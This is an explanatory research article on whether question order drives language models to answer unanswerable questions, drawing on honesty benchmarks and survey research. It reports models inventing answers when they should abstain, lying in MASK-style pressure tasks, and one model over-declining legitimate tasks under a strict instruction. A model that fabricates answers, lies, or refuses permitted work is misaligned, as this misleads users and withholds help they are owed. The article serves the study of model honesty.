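# Question order and answering momentum in tests of language model honesty

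## What is answering momentum, and why would it matter for an honesty test?

A language model will sometimes answer a question that has no answer, or one whose answer it can't know. For example, a model asked for an obscure person's birthday may give a date anyway. Researchers measure this tendency with tests that mix answerable and unanswerable items. An *answerable item* is a question whose answer the model knows or can find in the material it has been given. An *unanswerable item* is one where the right response is to say that the answer is unknown, missing or non-existent.

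Answering momentum is the hypothesis that a model becomes more likely to answer an unanswerable question after it has just answered a run of answerable ones. If this is true, the order of the questions in an honesty test affects its result. The name is a working label, since the research literature has no established term for the effect. No known study has tested the hypothesis directly.

If the effect exists, a model will look less honest on a test that puts its easy questions first than on one that asks every question separately. Two laboratories could then report different figures for the same model without either making a mistake. The effect would also matter outside tests. Many chatbot conversations are long runs of answerable questions, so an invented answer would tend to come just after the user has seen several good ones.

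### How one question can reach the next

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far, then selects one and adds it to the text. The text the model works from is its *context*. This includes the user's earlier questions and the model's own answers, so both can affect how the model answers the next question.

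The influence runs only forward, because in the usual design each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy when a prompt is badly arranged. It gave 21 models reading-comprehension questions with the passage either before or after the question and its answer options. Accuracy was about 14.7 points lower when the passage came last, which was close to the models' accuracy with no passage. So a question in a test can affect the answers to later questions but not to earlier ones.

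The tester decides whether the ninth question is in the context at all. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next by default, so the sender has to include the whole conversation each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes that company's text generation requests the same way. A tester can therefore ask each item in a *fresh context*, a new conversation with none of the other items in it, or in a *shared context*, where earlier items and responses are visible. Published tests differ in which of the two they use.

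Anthropic also notes that the sender can write the earlier "assistant" messages, so they need not have come from the model. An experimenter can therefore set the earlier answers exactly. Armstrong (2026) did this with 22 models in *Written Once, Read Differently* and found that a planted Yes or No shifts the answer to a different question about the same subject. This is *carryover*, the influence of an earlier response on a later one. However, the models in that study had to answer Yes or No every time, and abstaining was never the right response.

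### Accuracy, lying and abstention

"Honesty" can refer to several different things. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates two of them, accuracy and not lying, by comparing what a model states with what it believes. A model's belief here is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true.

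The benchmark first gives the model a task in which a falsehood would be convenient, such as writing publicity for a client with something to hide. It then asks about the same fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes "below 5%" in the first task has lied, whereas one that gives the same wrong figure in both cases is inaccurate but honest.

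In practice, more accurate models are not always more honest. Among 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that those built with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Newer models do much better, and the best scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard are now around 96%. However, that score is the share of cases without a lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases where the model has no stable belief, which together make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses.

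In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The model should not have answered, but the MASK procedure would record no lie, because a model that changes its answer each time has no stable belief to contradict.

Answering momentum is a claim about the third property, *abstention*, which means declining to answer because the answer is not known or not available. *AbstentionBench* (2025) defines abstention fairly broadly, to include saying "I don't know", expressing serious uncertainty, and pointing out a fault in the question. Answering the question as written, with no caveat, does not count. Abstention differs from *refusal*, which is declining a request because it is judged harmful or forbidden. The two can be worded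 similarly ("I can't provide that"), but *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as separate behaviours. A grader who lumps them together will mistake the effects of a cautious safety policy for awareness of ignorance.

### Why models guess in the first place

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average even when the odds are poor. Kalai and colleagues imagine two otherwise identical models, and the one that always guesses outscores the one that abstains when unsure. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Since developers tune their models to do well on such tests, the models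 still guess after training.

Their remedy is to announce a penalty. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number the tester picks. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and with t at 0.9 it costs nine. The number t is an explicit *answer threshold*: how sure a model has to be before it answers instead of abstaining. A model's behaviour implies some threshold even when nobody has announced one. The incentive argument explains why that threshold would generally be low. It leaves open whether the threshold stays where it is over the course of a test, and the momentum hypothesis is that it drifts downwards as answers pile up.

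### Measuring the effect

A toy test has 10 answerable and 10 unanswerable items, each asked in a fresh context. A model declines 3 of the answerable items, so its *over-abstention rate* is 30%. It answers 2 of the unanswerable ones, so its *false-answer rate* is 20%. Either rate is not very informative on its own, because a model can get a perfect over-abstention rate of zero by answering everything, or a perfect false-answer rate of zero by always saying "I don't know".

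Answering momentum can now be given a formula. For an unanswerable item u and a run of k answered items before it,

M(k) = P(answers item u after k answered answerable items) − P(answers item u in a fresh context)

If a model answers u in 20 of 100 fresh contexts and in 30 of 100 contexts where five answered questions come first, then M(5) is 0.10. The average of M(k) over many unanswerable items is the change in the false-answer rate.

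The repetitions are needed because models do not respond consistently to the same task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks using software tools, half of which the model ought to decline or query. When GPT-5.5 was given the whole set three times, the outcome varied between repetitions on 16% of the tasks it should have declined. We could therefore learn very little about M from a single pair of responses, one with the run of earlier questions and one without.

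A positive M is plausible because the context has become a transcript in which every question gets an answer, and a system built to continue text may continue that pattern. M would be zero if the model's response depended only on the current item. M could also be negative. After nine questions about the capitals of real countries, a question about the capital of an invented one may stand out more than it would alone. This contrast effect would make a model look better on a mixed test than on separate questions. An average near zero is harder to interpret, since it could also come from a mixture of items with positive and negative effects.

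Question order is easy to confuse with option order and document order. Option order is the arrangement of answer choices within one multiple-choice question. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found gaps of roughly 13 to 75 points between the best and worst arrangements for two models of the time. Document order is the position of source material in a prompt, which varied in the passage experiment above and is also behind the well-known difficulty models have had recalling information from the middle of a long text. Both kinds of order can change an answer even when the test contains only one question, so their effects are not evidence of momentum.

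### A moved threshold or a lost distinction

Suppose the toy model's false-answer rate rises from 20% to 30% after a run of answered items, so M is 0.10. At least two different changes could explain the increase. The model may have become more likely to answer any item, or it may have become worse at telling the two kinds of item apart.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, has a measure for each. Let H be the share of answerable items that the model answers and F its false-answer rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In the form used by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, with answering in place of acting, the measures are

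d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, or how well the model separates answerable from unanswerable items. The criterion c reflects the model's threshold for answering, and a positive value means the model is reluctant to answer. The toy numbers give the following values.

| Condition | Over-abstention rate | False-answer rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
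| After a run, threshold lower | 20% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After a run, discrimination weaker | 40% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

M is the same in the last two rows, but the over-abstention rate differs. It falls when the threshold drops and rises when discrimination weakens. In each of the first two rows, the model chooses correctly between answering and abstaining on 15 of 20 items, so a test that reported only this overall score would show no change between them.

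Similar accuracy scores can also hide opposite biases in real models. Dong and colleagues compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. The models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

The clearest case of a threshold moving within one model comes from Liu and colleagues, who added a strict instruction to Claude Opus 4.7's prompt to check each request and decline if anything was wrong. The model's success rate on tasks it should decline rose from 79.0% to 92.9%, but the share of good tasks on which it abstained also rose, from 18.8% to 40.7%, and d′ barely changed (1.73 to 1.77). The instruction had made the model more reluctant overall. If momentum is a threshold effect, a run of answered questions would shift the threshold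 the other way, making the model less reluctant.

The distinction also affects the remedy. If the model's threshold for answering has dropped, a sentence in the prompt might restore it. But if the model can no longer distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, the added sentence would make it answer fewer unanswerable questions only by making it decline more answerable ones.

The two changes may occur together, though. The same strict instruction shifted Gemini 3 Flash's threshold and also raised its d′ from 1.49 to 1.90. Cacioli (2026) reports a similar result in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. In experiments on people, changing the rewards moves the threshold without affecting discrimination, and Cacioli tested whether temperature does the same in three models. Across 168,000 trials, it changed both.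 A run of answered questions could also change both. It lengthens the context as well as filling it with answers, so it might make the model worse at distinguishing the two kinds of item while also lowering its threshold.

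## When can one test question affect the next?

When a tester gives every item a fresh context, a model answering item 500 has no access to items 1 to 499, so their order in the dataset file cannot affect its answer. Shuffling the file would change the scores only by the usual variation between repeated runs, and answering momentum could not occur.

If a company updates its model partway through such a run, the result can look like an order effect. The later items go to a different model from the earlier ones, so their answers may differ even though no answer has influenced another. Large tests take time, and the responses in one test described below came in over three days.

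Someone who pastes a whole dataset into one chat window creates a shared context, though, even if its authors always asked the questions separately.

### How current honesty tests present their items

EHQ-3000 has the clearest documentation on this point. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) describe this set of 3,000 questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* and built it to catch models answering beyond their knowledge. A quarter of the questions are about people, places or works that don't exist, a quarter are about events after the model's training data ends, and a quarter ask for real but very obscure facts. The rest come with a document from which the researchers have removed the answer. Every question is a single-turn prompt, and the researchers switched off conversation history through a setting in the request. They list multi-turn behaviour as outside the test's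 scope.

The overall score combines how often a model abstains or hedges, how often it avoids a flat false answer, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across 14 models, scores range from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, where 1 is the best possible. By the study's automatic labels, GPT-4o mini gave a flat answer to about 72% of the questions and Claude 5 Sonnet to about 26%, and question order can't explain any of that gap.

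Each item does have a second turn, though, in which the model rates its confidence. Models are instructed to report zero if they gave no answer, but they did so after only 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Two Claude models mostly gave figures such as 0.95, which plausibly describe confidence in the decision to decline. Şenol and colleagues therefore excluded ratings that followed an abstention when they measured calibration. Even in a test with fresh contexts, one response can affect the next, but only within a single item.

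*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Each entry has one prompt, made up of a question and sometimes a background passage, and a label for whether the model should abstain. This format suggests one item per request, but the description of the set-up doesn't state that each prompt starts a new conversation.

The items themselves provide better evidence. For three mathematics and science datasets, the researchers kept each full question and added a copy with the background removed. A model that received both in one conversation could take the missing facts from the full question, and the stripped copy might no longer be unanswerable. The items therefore very likely run separately. In EHQ-3000, Şenol and colleagues similarly asked 259 of the document questions both with a value missing and with it restored. Models abstained on 96.6% of the incomplete versions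 and answered 99.2% of the restored ones correctly, a contrast that would be hard to interpret if both versions had been in the same context.

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version, described in Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 difficult questions. All have definite answers, so an unanswerable question is one whose answer the model being tested doesn't know. The prompt names the topic and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The model then gets one question, with no tools or other material. Artificial Analysis normally gives instructions without solved examples, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

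Neither document states outright that each question starts a new conversation, but a remark about costs strongly suggests it. Jackson and colleagues note that all models receive inputs of identical length. In a shared context, a model's earlier answers would become part of its next input, so a wordy model would receive longer inputs than a terse one.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads the table with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions. It could have abstained on all of the 21% that it didn't get right, but it gave wrong answers to more than half of them. The best net score on the original test in November 2025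 was 4.8, and most models score lower on the new version.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. This is close to a false-answer rate. The lowest value is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

If these tests do use a fresh context for every question, momentum can't distort their scores, so the scores don't measure how momentum affects a model in a long chat. A model that guesses on 4% of isolated questions might guess more often late in a long chat.

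### Solved examples ahead of each item

A *demonstration* is a solved example that the tester puts in the prompt before the test item. Researchers call a test with five demonstrations "five-shot" and a test with none "zero-shot". When a test uses demonstrations, each prompt still contains only one test item, but that item follows a short series of questions and answers.

An influential early case is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and its standard prompt for text-generating models begins with a fixed primer of six questions and answers. The questions cover life expectancy in the United States, who was president in 1955, which party he belonged to, the square root of a banana, how a telescope works and where the 1992 Olympics were held. The answer to the banana question is "I have no comment", and the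 other five questions have correct answers.

The primer has five answered items and one declined item. The declined item is fourth, so every test question comes directly after two answered ones. If momentum exists, this primer could produce some of it. It could also have the opposite effect, because it shows the model that declining is allowed and gives it the words to do so. A primer with six answered items would have an unbroken run of answers but no example of declining, so a comparison of the two primers could not show which of these changes caused a difference in results.

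A more recent example is Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions that Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* Each question has five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the above". The researchers made half of the questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one. The main experiments were zero-shot, but a side experiment put five demonstrations before questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The change in abstention differed between the two models tested, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B.

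That experiment is only loosely related to momentum, and Madhusudhan and colleagues describe it as preliminary. Their description doesn't include the most important number, which is how many of the five examples ended in "I don't know". The examples would be a run in the sense of M(5), the change in the chance of answering after five answered items, only if all five were answered.

When every item gets the same demonstrations, the order of the test items still has no effect. Any momentum would come from the demonstrations and would be present for every item. Two laboratories using the same questions could get different results because their demonstrations differ, and shuffling the test items would not reveal the cause.

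### Several questions in one prompt

A tester can also put several test items into one request. Cheng, Kasai and Yu studied this in *Batch Prompting* (2023) as a way to save money. The tester sends the instructions and demonstrations once per batch instead of once per question, and batches of six cut the number of tokens by up to a factor of five. The model was always supposed to answer in the tasks they used, such as commonsense questions and arithmetic, so the results aren't evidence about abstention.

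In their format, the prompt lists all the numbered questions and the model then writes all the numbered answers. The model has every question in its context before it writes the first answer, so even the last question can influence the first answer, while an answer can only influence later answers. Momentum, as defined here, concerns the effect of having answered, and a batch in this format mixes that effect with the effect of having seen what kinds of questions are in the group.

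Order would matter a great deal in a large batch. If a batch has 10 answerable items followed by 10 unanswerable ones, and the model answers all the answerable ones, the first unanswerable item follows a run of 10 answers. Abstaining there would end the run, but inventing an answer would extend it to 11, so one mistake could make the next more likely.

In a random order, an unanswerable item has on average five answerable items somewhere before it, but only 10/11, or about 0.9, directly before it with no other unanswerable item in between. Random mixing therefore produces few long runs of answerable items. If momentum requires a long unbroken run, a shuffled batch could show almost none of it even though the effect is real.

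### Conversations and long sessions

Some tests are designed as conversations. QuAC (Choi et al., 2018) contains about 14,000 dialogues with roughly 100,000 questions. In each dialogue, a person playing a student asks about a Wikipedia passage they can't see, and a person playing a teacher answers from the passage or says it doesn't contain the answer. About a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. A model taking the test sees the earlier part of the dialogue, so an unanswerable question can follow several answered ones.

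This makes QuAC the closest match to the momentum hypothesis among these examples, but it has two drawbacks. The student chose each question after reading the previous answers, so later questions differ from earlier ones in topic and probably in difficulty. The usual evaluation also gives the model the human teacher's earlier answers instead of its own. A higher false-answer rate late in the dialogues could therefore have several causes.

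HealthBench, an OpenAI test that Artificial Analysis also runs, has the model write the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the replies. Here too, a reply can depend on earlier turns in the same conversation, but not on the order of the 5,000 conversations.

Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, have the longest shared contexts. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Artificial Analysis lets the agent take up to 500 steps and always see its full transcript. By step 300, the context may contain hundreds of actions that mostly worked. If the agent then needs a file or a figure that doesn't exist, momentum would make it more likely to invent one than to stop. The test wouldn't show this directly, because it grades each task as passed or failed.

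Some long sessions discard part of their history. In another of the firm's tests, GDPval-AA v2.1, the agent writes a summary once it has used more than 70% of the available context, and the software then clears the earlier steps. A run of past successes would remain only as a few lines of that summary. If momentum comes from the visible pattern of question and answer, it should weaken after the earlier steps are cleared.

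AA-Briefcase v1.1 separates its tasks further. It simulates business projects lasting several weeks, with two to five linked tasks per week, but the agent completes each task in an independent run without its own earlier submissions. Later tasks may come with finished work from earlier ones, which is identical for every model. The agent can also abandon a task it concludes is impossible, which is a form of abstention. Momentum could build up within a task, which can last up to 500 turns, but an agent's own answers in week one can't affect its answers in week three. They might in a real office, where a person could keep the same session open throughout.

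The table lists these tests by how they present their items.

| Test | Presentation | Could momentum arise? |
|---|---|---|
| EHQ-3000 | Single-turn questions, conversation history off | No, not between items |
| AbstentionBench | One prompt per item; new conversation not stated, but very likely | Very unlikely |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | One question at a time, no examples; new conversation not stated, but very likely | Very unlikely |
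| Abstain-QA, main experiments | Zero-shot multiple-choice questions | No, if each question is sent alone |
| Abstain-QA, five-shot | Five solved examples before each question | Yes, from the examples |
| TruthfulQA with its primer | Five answered examples and one declined before each question | Yes, from the primer |
| Batch prompting | Several questions in one prompt, then all the answers | Yes, between items in a batch |
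| QuAC | Questions within a running dialogue | Yes, within a dialogue |
| HealthBench | Next reply in an existing conversation | Yes, from earlier turns |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | One task with the full transcript visible | Yes, within a task |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | One task, with older steps replaced by a summary | Yes, but perhaps less after a summary |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Linked tasks in independent runs | Within a task, but not from the agent's earlier submissions |

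## What do surveys of people show about question order?

An interviewer can't erase a person's memory between questions, so all the questions in a survey share one context. Survey researchers have studied how this affects answers since the 1940s, mostly with split ballots. They randomly divide a sample in half, ask each half the same questions in a different order, and compare the answers.

In a split-ballot poll in September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among the half asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. Among the half asked about Gore first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% for Clinton. Kang (2026) points out in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that Gore's lead was 18 points when comparing the ratings each man got when asked about first, but only 3 points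 when comparing those each got when asked about second.

*Assimilation* moves an answer towards the answer before it, and *contrast* moves it away. Both ratings in the Gallup poll show assimilation. Clinton's rating was 7 points higher when people were asked about him after Gore, whom they trusted more, and Gore's was 8 points lower when they were asked about him after Clinton. Two ratings can also both rise in second position, which Moore (2002) calls an additive effect, or both fall, which he calls a subtractive effect (*Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*).

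Answering momentum would be a form of assimilation, since a model's response to an unanswerable question would become more like its earlier responses. However, the poll only shows that question order can change which answer people give, while momentum is about whether a model answers at all.

### Classic experiments and their replication

The table adds four older American results, which Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) discuss in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. Each figure is the share of people who said yes.

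| Question | In first position | In second position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clinton honest? (1997) | 50% | 57% | Assimilation |
| Is Gore honest? (1997) | 68% | 60% | Assimilation |
| Should the US admit Communist reporters? (1948) | 37% | 73% | Assimilation |
| May unions fund political campaigns? (1947) | 23% | 16% | Assimilation |
| May businesses fund political campaigns? (1947) | 14% | 24% | Assimilation |
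| Should abortion be legal if a married woman wants no more children? (1979) | 61% | 48% | Contrast |

The other question in the 1948 survey was whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. People who had just said it should were far more willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig attributed this to a norm of evenhandedness, and explained the results on unions and businesses the same way. The norm affects answers only if people accept it, favour one of the two groups, and don't think of the norm until they hear the second question.

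The abortion result comes from Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose experiments around 1980 shaped much of the later research. Support for abortion for a woman who wants no more children was 12.6 points lower when people had first been asked about a serious defect in the baby. Order hardly changed answers to the question about a defect. One explanation, called subtraction, is that people who have just answered about birth defects assume the researcher is now asking about the remaining reasons for not wanting a child. Another is that not wanting more children seems a weaker reason when compared with a very strong one. A follow-up study provides evidence against subtraction. Researchers asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion for a woman who wants no more children, and nobody mentioned birth defects.

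Stark and colleagues repeated the campaign-funding and abortion experiments between 2013 and 2015, in a project with 25,640 participants from 12 countries. In the new American sample, when asked about second, union contributions lost support, from 43% to 38%, and business contributions gained it, from 37% to 43%. Support for abortion fell by 10 points in one American sample and by about 21 in each of two German samples, but didn't fall in Japan.

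It also fell by about 10 points in Denmark and Norway, where people approved of abortion almost equally for both reasons. Neither explanation predicts a change there. The abortion effect is clearly real, but its cause is still uncertain after more than three decades.

### Order effects among unrelated questions

Researchers chose those pairs because they expected one question to affect the other. Order effects are much rarer among questions that nobody picked for that purpose. Schuman and Presser examined 113 attitude questions in a 1971 Detroit survey. These questions came after other experiments in the survey, so respondents had gone through different sequences of questions before reaching them. Answers to eight of the questions differed significantly, about two more than chance would produce, and the researchers judged three of the differences to be real.

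Tom Smith, a director of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, did a larger search for order effects. *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (Smith, 1988) compared answers across versions of the questionnaire, using 502 variables from 1988 and 442 from 1989. After adjustment for the sampling design, about 3% differed significantly in each year, less than the 5% expected by chance. Smith then checked the suspicious cases against other years and concluded that 11 or 12 questions probably had real order effects.

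These counts are probably too low. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* explains that both surveys kept closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the questions most likely to affect each other. But when an honesty test puts a chemistry question right after one about a minor poet, the human evidence gives little reason to expect the meaning of the earlier question to affect the answer to the later one.

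Momentum across such questions would have to be what Schuman and Presser call a sequence effect. Sequence effects depend on how far the interview has progressed, regardless of what the earlier questions were about. Fatigue is one example, and another is rapport, the trust that builds between respondent and interviewer.

Smith also found that in 8 of the 10 examples he could check, the order effect depended on how the person answered the earlier question. In one of them, respondents said whether the lot of the average man was getting worse and whether it was unfair to have a child. Among people who agreed with the first statement, 51% agreed with the second when it came right after the first, compared with 32% when other questions separated the two. Among people who disagreed with the first statement, the figures were 22% and 20%.

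The same check would be useful for momentum. If answering causes the effect, a run of answerable questions that the model declined shouldn't make it more likely to answer the next one. If the run has the same effect whether the model answered or declined, the cause is something about seeing the questions.

Evidence on how long order effects last is mixed. Some survive a long series of unrelated questions, but a meta-analysis that Smith describes found that intervening questions weaken them. In one survey, questions about alienation lowered people's confidence in the first institution on a list of 13 but had no significant effect on the other 12. If momentum worked like that, it would appear only on the first unanswerable item after a run and would mostly disappear in an average over a block of ten.

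### Where an earlier question enters the answering process

The psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divided answering a survey question into four steps, and an earlier question can affect each one.

1. **Interpretation.** The person works out what the question means, for example whether "honest" covers Clinton's private life.
2. **Retrieval.** The person recalls relevant facts and feelings. A question about Gore may have brought the administration's successes or its scandals to mind.
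3. **Judgment.** The person weighs what has come to mind. Clinton may seem better or worse with Gore as the standard of comparison.
4. **Response selection.** The person fits the judgment to the available answers, and may adjust it to look consistent or to make a good impression.

Tourangeau and Rasinski propose that an earlier question can influence each step in two directions, which they call carryover and backfire. Carryover in this narrower sense is mostly automatic and resembles assimilation. In backfire, people more consciously reject the earlier question's influence.

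The scheme is mainly about opinions, but it can be extended to "I don't know" answers. A person may say "I don't know" because nothing comes to mind, because what comes to mind seems insufficient, or because they are reluctant to commit. Momentum fits most naturally into the last step, where it would lower the threshold for answering. An earlier question could instead weaken the model's discrimination if it changed how the model interpreted the later question or what it retrieved.

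### What failing hard questions does to people

In 1984, George Bishop, Robert Oldendick and Alfred Tuchfarber studied a case much closer to honesty testing. They looked at what happens to people's reported interest in politics after they have had to admit not knowing something about it. Smith gives figures from a 1983–84 telephone experiment in the Cincinnati area, which Bishop published in 1987.

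The interviewers asked two difficult questions about the actions and votes of the respondent's representative in Congress. They also asked how closely the respondent followed politics. This question came before the difficult ones for some respondents and after them for others. The table shows how many said they followed politics "most of the time", with the number of people in brackets.

| Questions about Congress the person claimed to know | Interest question first | Interest question after the hard ones |
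|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% (50) | 67% (36) |
| One | 55% (199) | 38% (162) |
| Neither | 31% (651) | 21% (669) |

Among all respondents, the share fell from about 39% to 26%. The drop is striking because questions about politics usually raise reported interest in it. Roughly three-quarters of the respondents couldn't claim to know either thing. A natural reading is that people who have just said "I don't know" conclude that they can't be following politics very closely.

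The opposite effect would look a lot like momentum. After a run of successful answers, people might think they know a subject well and attempt questions they would otherwise have declined. The experiment gives no support for this. People who claimed to know both answers didn't report more interest afterwards, although the two groups are so small that a difference of 7 points means very little. The experiment also gave no group easy questions, and it measured how people described themselves, not whether they attempted another question.

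### Late answers in long questionnaires

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, tested how responses change during a questionnaire. They told volunteers in Croatia that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and 75%, 65% and 62% of them, respectively, started it. The survey's thematic blocks were in random order, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. This separates the effect of a question's position from the effect of its content.

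In Galesic and Bosnjak's study, later answers were faster, shorter and more uniform. They had also predicted that people would skip more questions towards the end. Their abstract doesn't report this, but Revilla and Hoehne (2020) say the study found it. Revilla and Hoehne also cite a 2004 experiment by Deutskens and colleagues in which longer online surveys produced a higher proportion of "don't know" answers.

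The evidence from other studies is weaker. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, describe a comparison in which people left 10% of the questions blank in a 24-page paper questionnaire and 6% in a 15-page one. The shorter version may have omitted questions that people tend to skip. In their own experiment, Hanson and colleagues gave Austrians either the full European Social Survey, which takes about 50 minutes, or a 35-minute version. The quality of the answers was generally similar.

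Where length has an effect, it mostly makes people answer less, which is the opposite of momentum. But tired people sometimes keep answering with less thought. The psychologist Jon Krosnick uses the term *satisficing* for giving an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one, and picking any option can take as little effort as saying "don't know". *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* analysed 548 Gallup telephone experiments and found that people tended to choose the option they had heard last, more often after many earlier questions. Satisficing may also explain the more uniform answers in the Croatian survey, since repeating the previous rating is easy.

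### Learning to avoid the next question

People can also learn during a survey that some answers make it longer. A *filter question* determines whether someone gets further questions. For example, a person who says they bought clothes last month may then have to say what they bought, when and for how much. In the *interleafed* format, the follow-up questions come straight after each filter. In the *grouped* format, the interviewer asks all the filters first, so respondents answer them before they can learn that a yes leads to more questions.

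Earlier experiments with questions about mental health had found fewer yeses to later filters in the interleafed format. In *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (2011), Frauke Kreuter and colleagues tested whether this also happens with less sensitive topics. It generally did. The gap between the formats widened with each additional filter, and harder follow-up questions also made it larger. These are signs of learning, since someone who merely disliked a topic would have no reason to give fewer yeses as the survey continued.

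The gap alone doesn't show which format gives truer answers. People in the interleafed format might say no to save time, or people in the grouped format might say yes too readily out of *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with any question. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tested both explanations by linking telephone answers to administrative records. They found strong support for the time-saving explanation and less for acquiescence. The grouped format was more accurate, though underreporting in the interleafed format didn't occur every time.

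Most of the difference between the two formats came from people saying no in the one that wasn't grouped, so it would be a mistake to read the run of yeses in the grouped format mainly as a habit building up. A tester who measures momentum by comparing two shared contexts could make the same mistake. The fresh-context rate in the definition of M prevents this by showing which context's rate has moved.

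Grouping also had a drawback, as Kreuter and colleagues found that respondents left more of the follow-up questions unanswered in the grouped format. By then they had committed themselves to the extra questions, and some evidently stopped answering.

### Which human causes could have a counterpart in a model?

A survey percentage describes many people, whereas a model is more like a single respondent. Kang asked a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders, keeping its first answer in the conversation. Its answer probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. On items like these, an earlier answer either reverses the response or leaves it unchanged. A 10-point rise in the false-answer rate could therefore mean that the model's response reversed on one unanswerable item in ten and stayed the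 same on the rest.

Fatigue has no direct counterpart in models, because a model applies the same network to its five-hundredth question as to its first. A very long context can still make its answers worse by reducing discrimination, but this needn't make it abstain more. Learned avoidance is also unlikely. A model can learn from its context that a yes leads to more questions, but an ordinary test gives it no obvious reason to avoid them. Fatigue and learned avoidance are the clearest causes of people answering less, but they are poor guides to models, so their effect on people isn't strong evidence against momentum.

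**Politeness** is harder to judge. Developers train models to be helpful, so a reluctance to disappoint the user could well affect their answers. But this reluctance would already be present at the first question, and an order effect needs something that grows over the course of the questions. In people, both rapport and familiarity with the role of respondent can grow during an interview. Familiarity has a plausible counterpart in models, because a context full of short factual answers shows the model what a reply in this conversation looks like.

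A **wish to seem consistent** could also have a counterpart in language models. The model's earlier answers are in the context word for word, and Armstrong's experiment with planted answers showed that they can change a later Yes or No. However, a model can name the capital of France and then say that an invented country has no capital without being inconsistent. This wish would produce answering momentum only if the model were keeping up an impression, such as that of an expert who always has an answer. Bishop's result suggests the reverse could also happen. A model whose context contains several admissions of ignorance might decline later questions it could have answered.

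**Inference about the questioner** is probably the most interesting case, because it would make momentum partly reasonable. People assume that a questioner has a purpose, as in the subtraction explanation of the abortion result. Someone who has heard five ordinary quiz questions has reason to expect that the sixth also has an answer.

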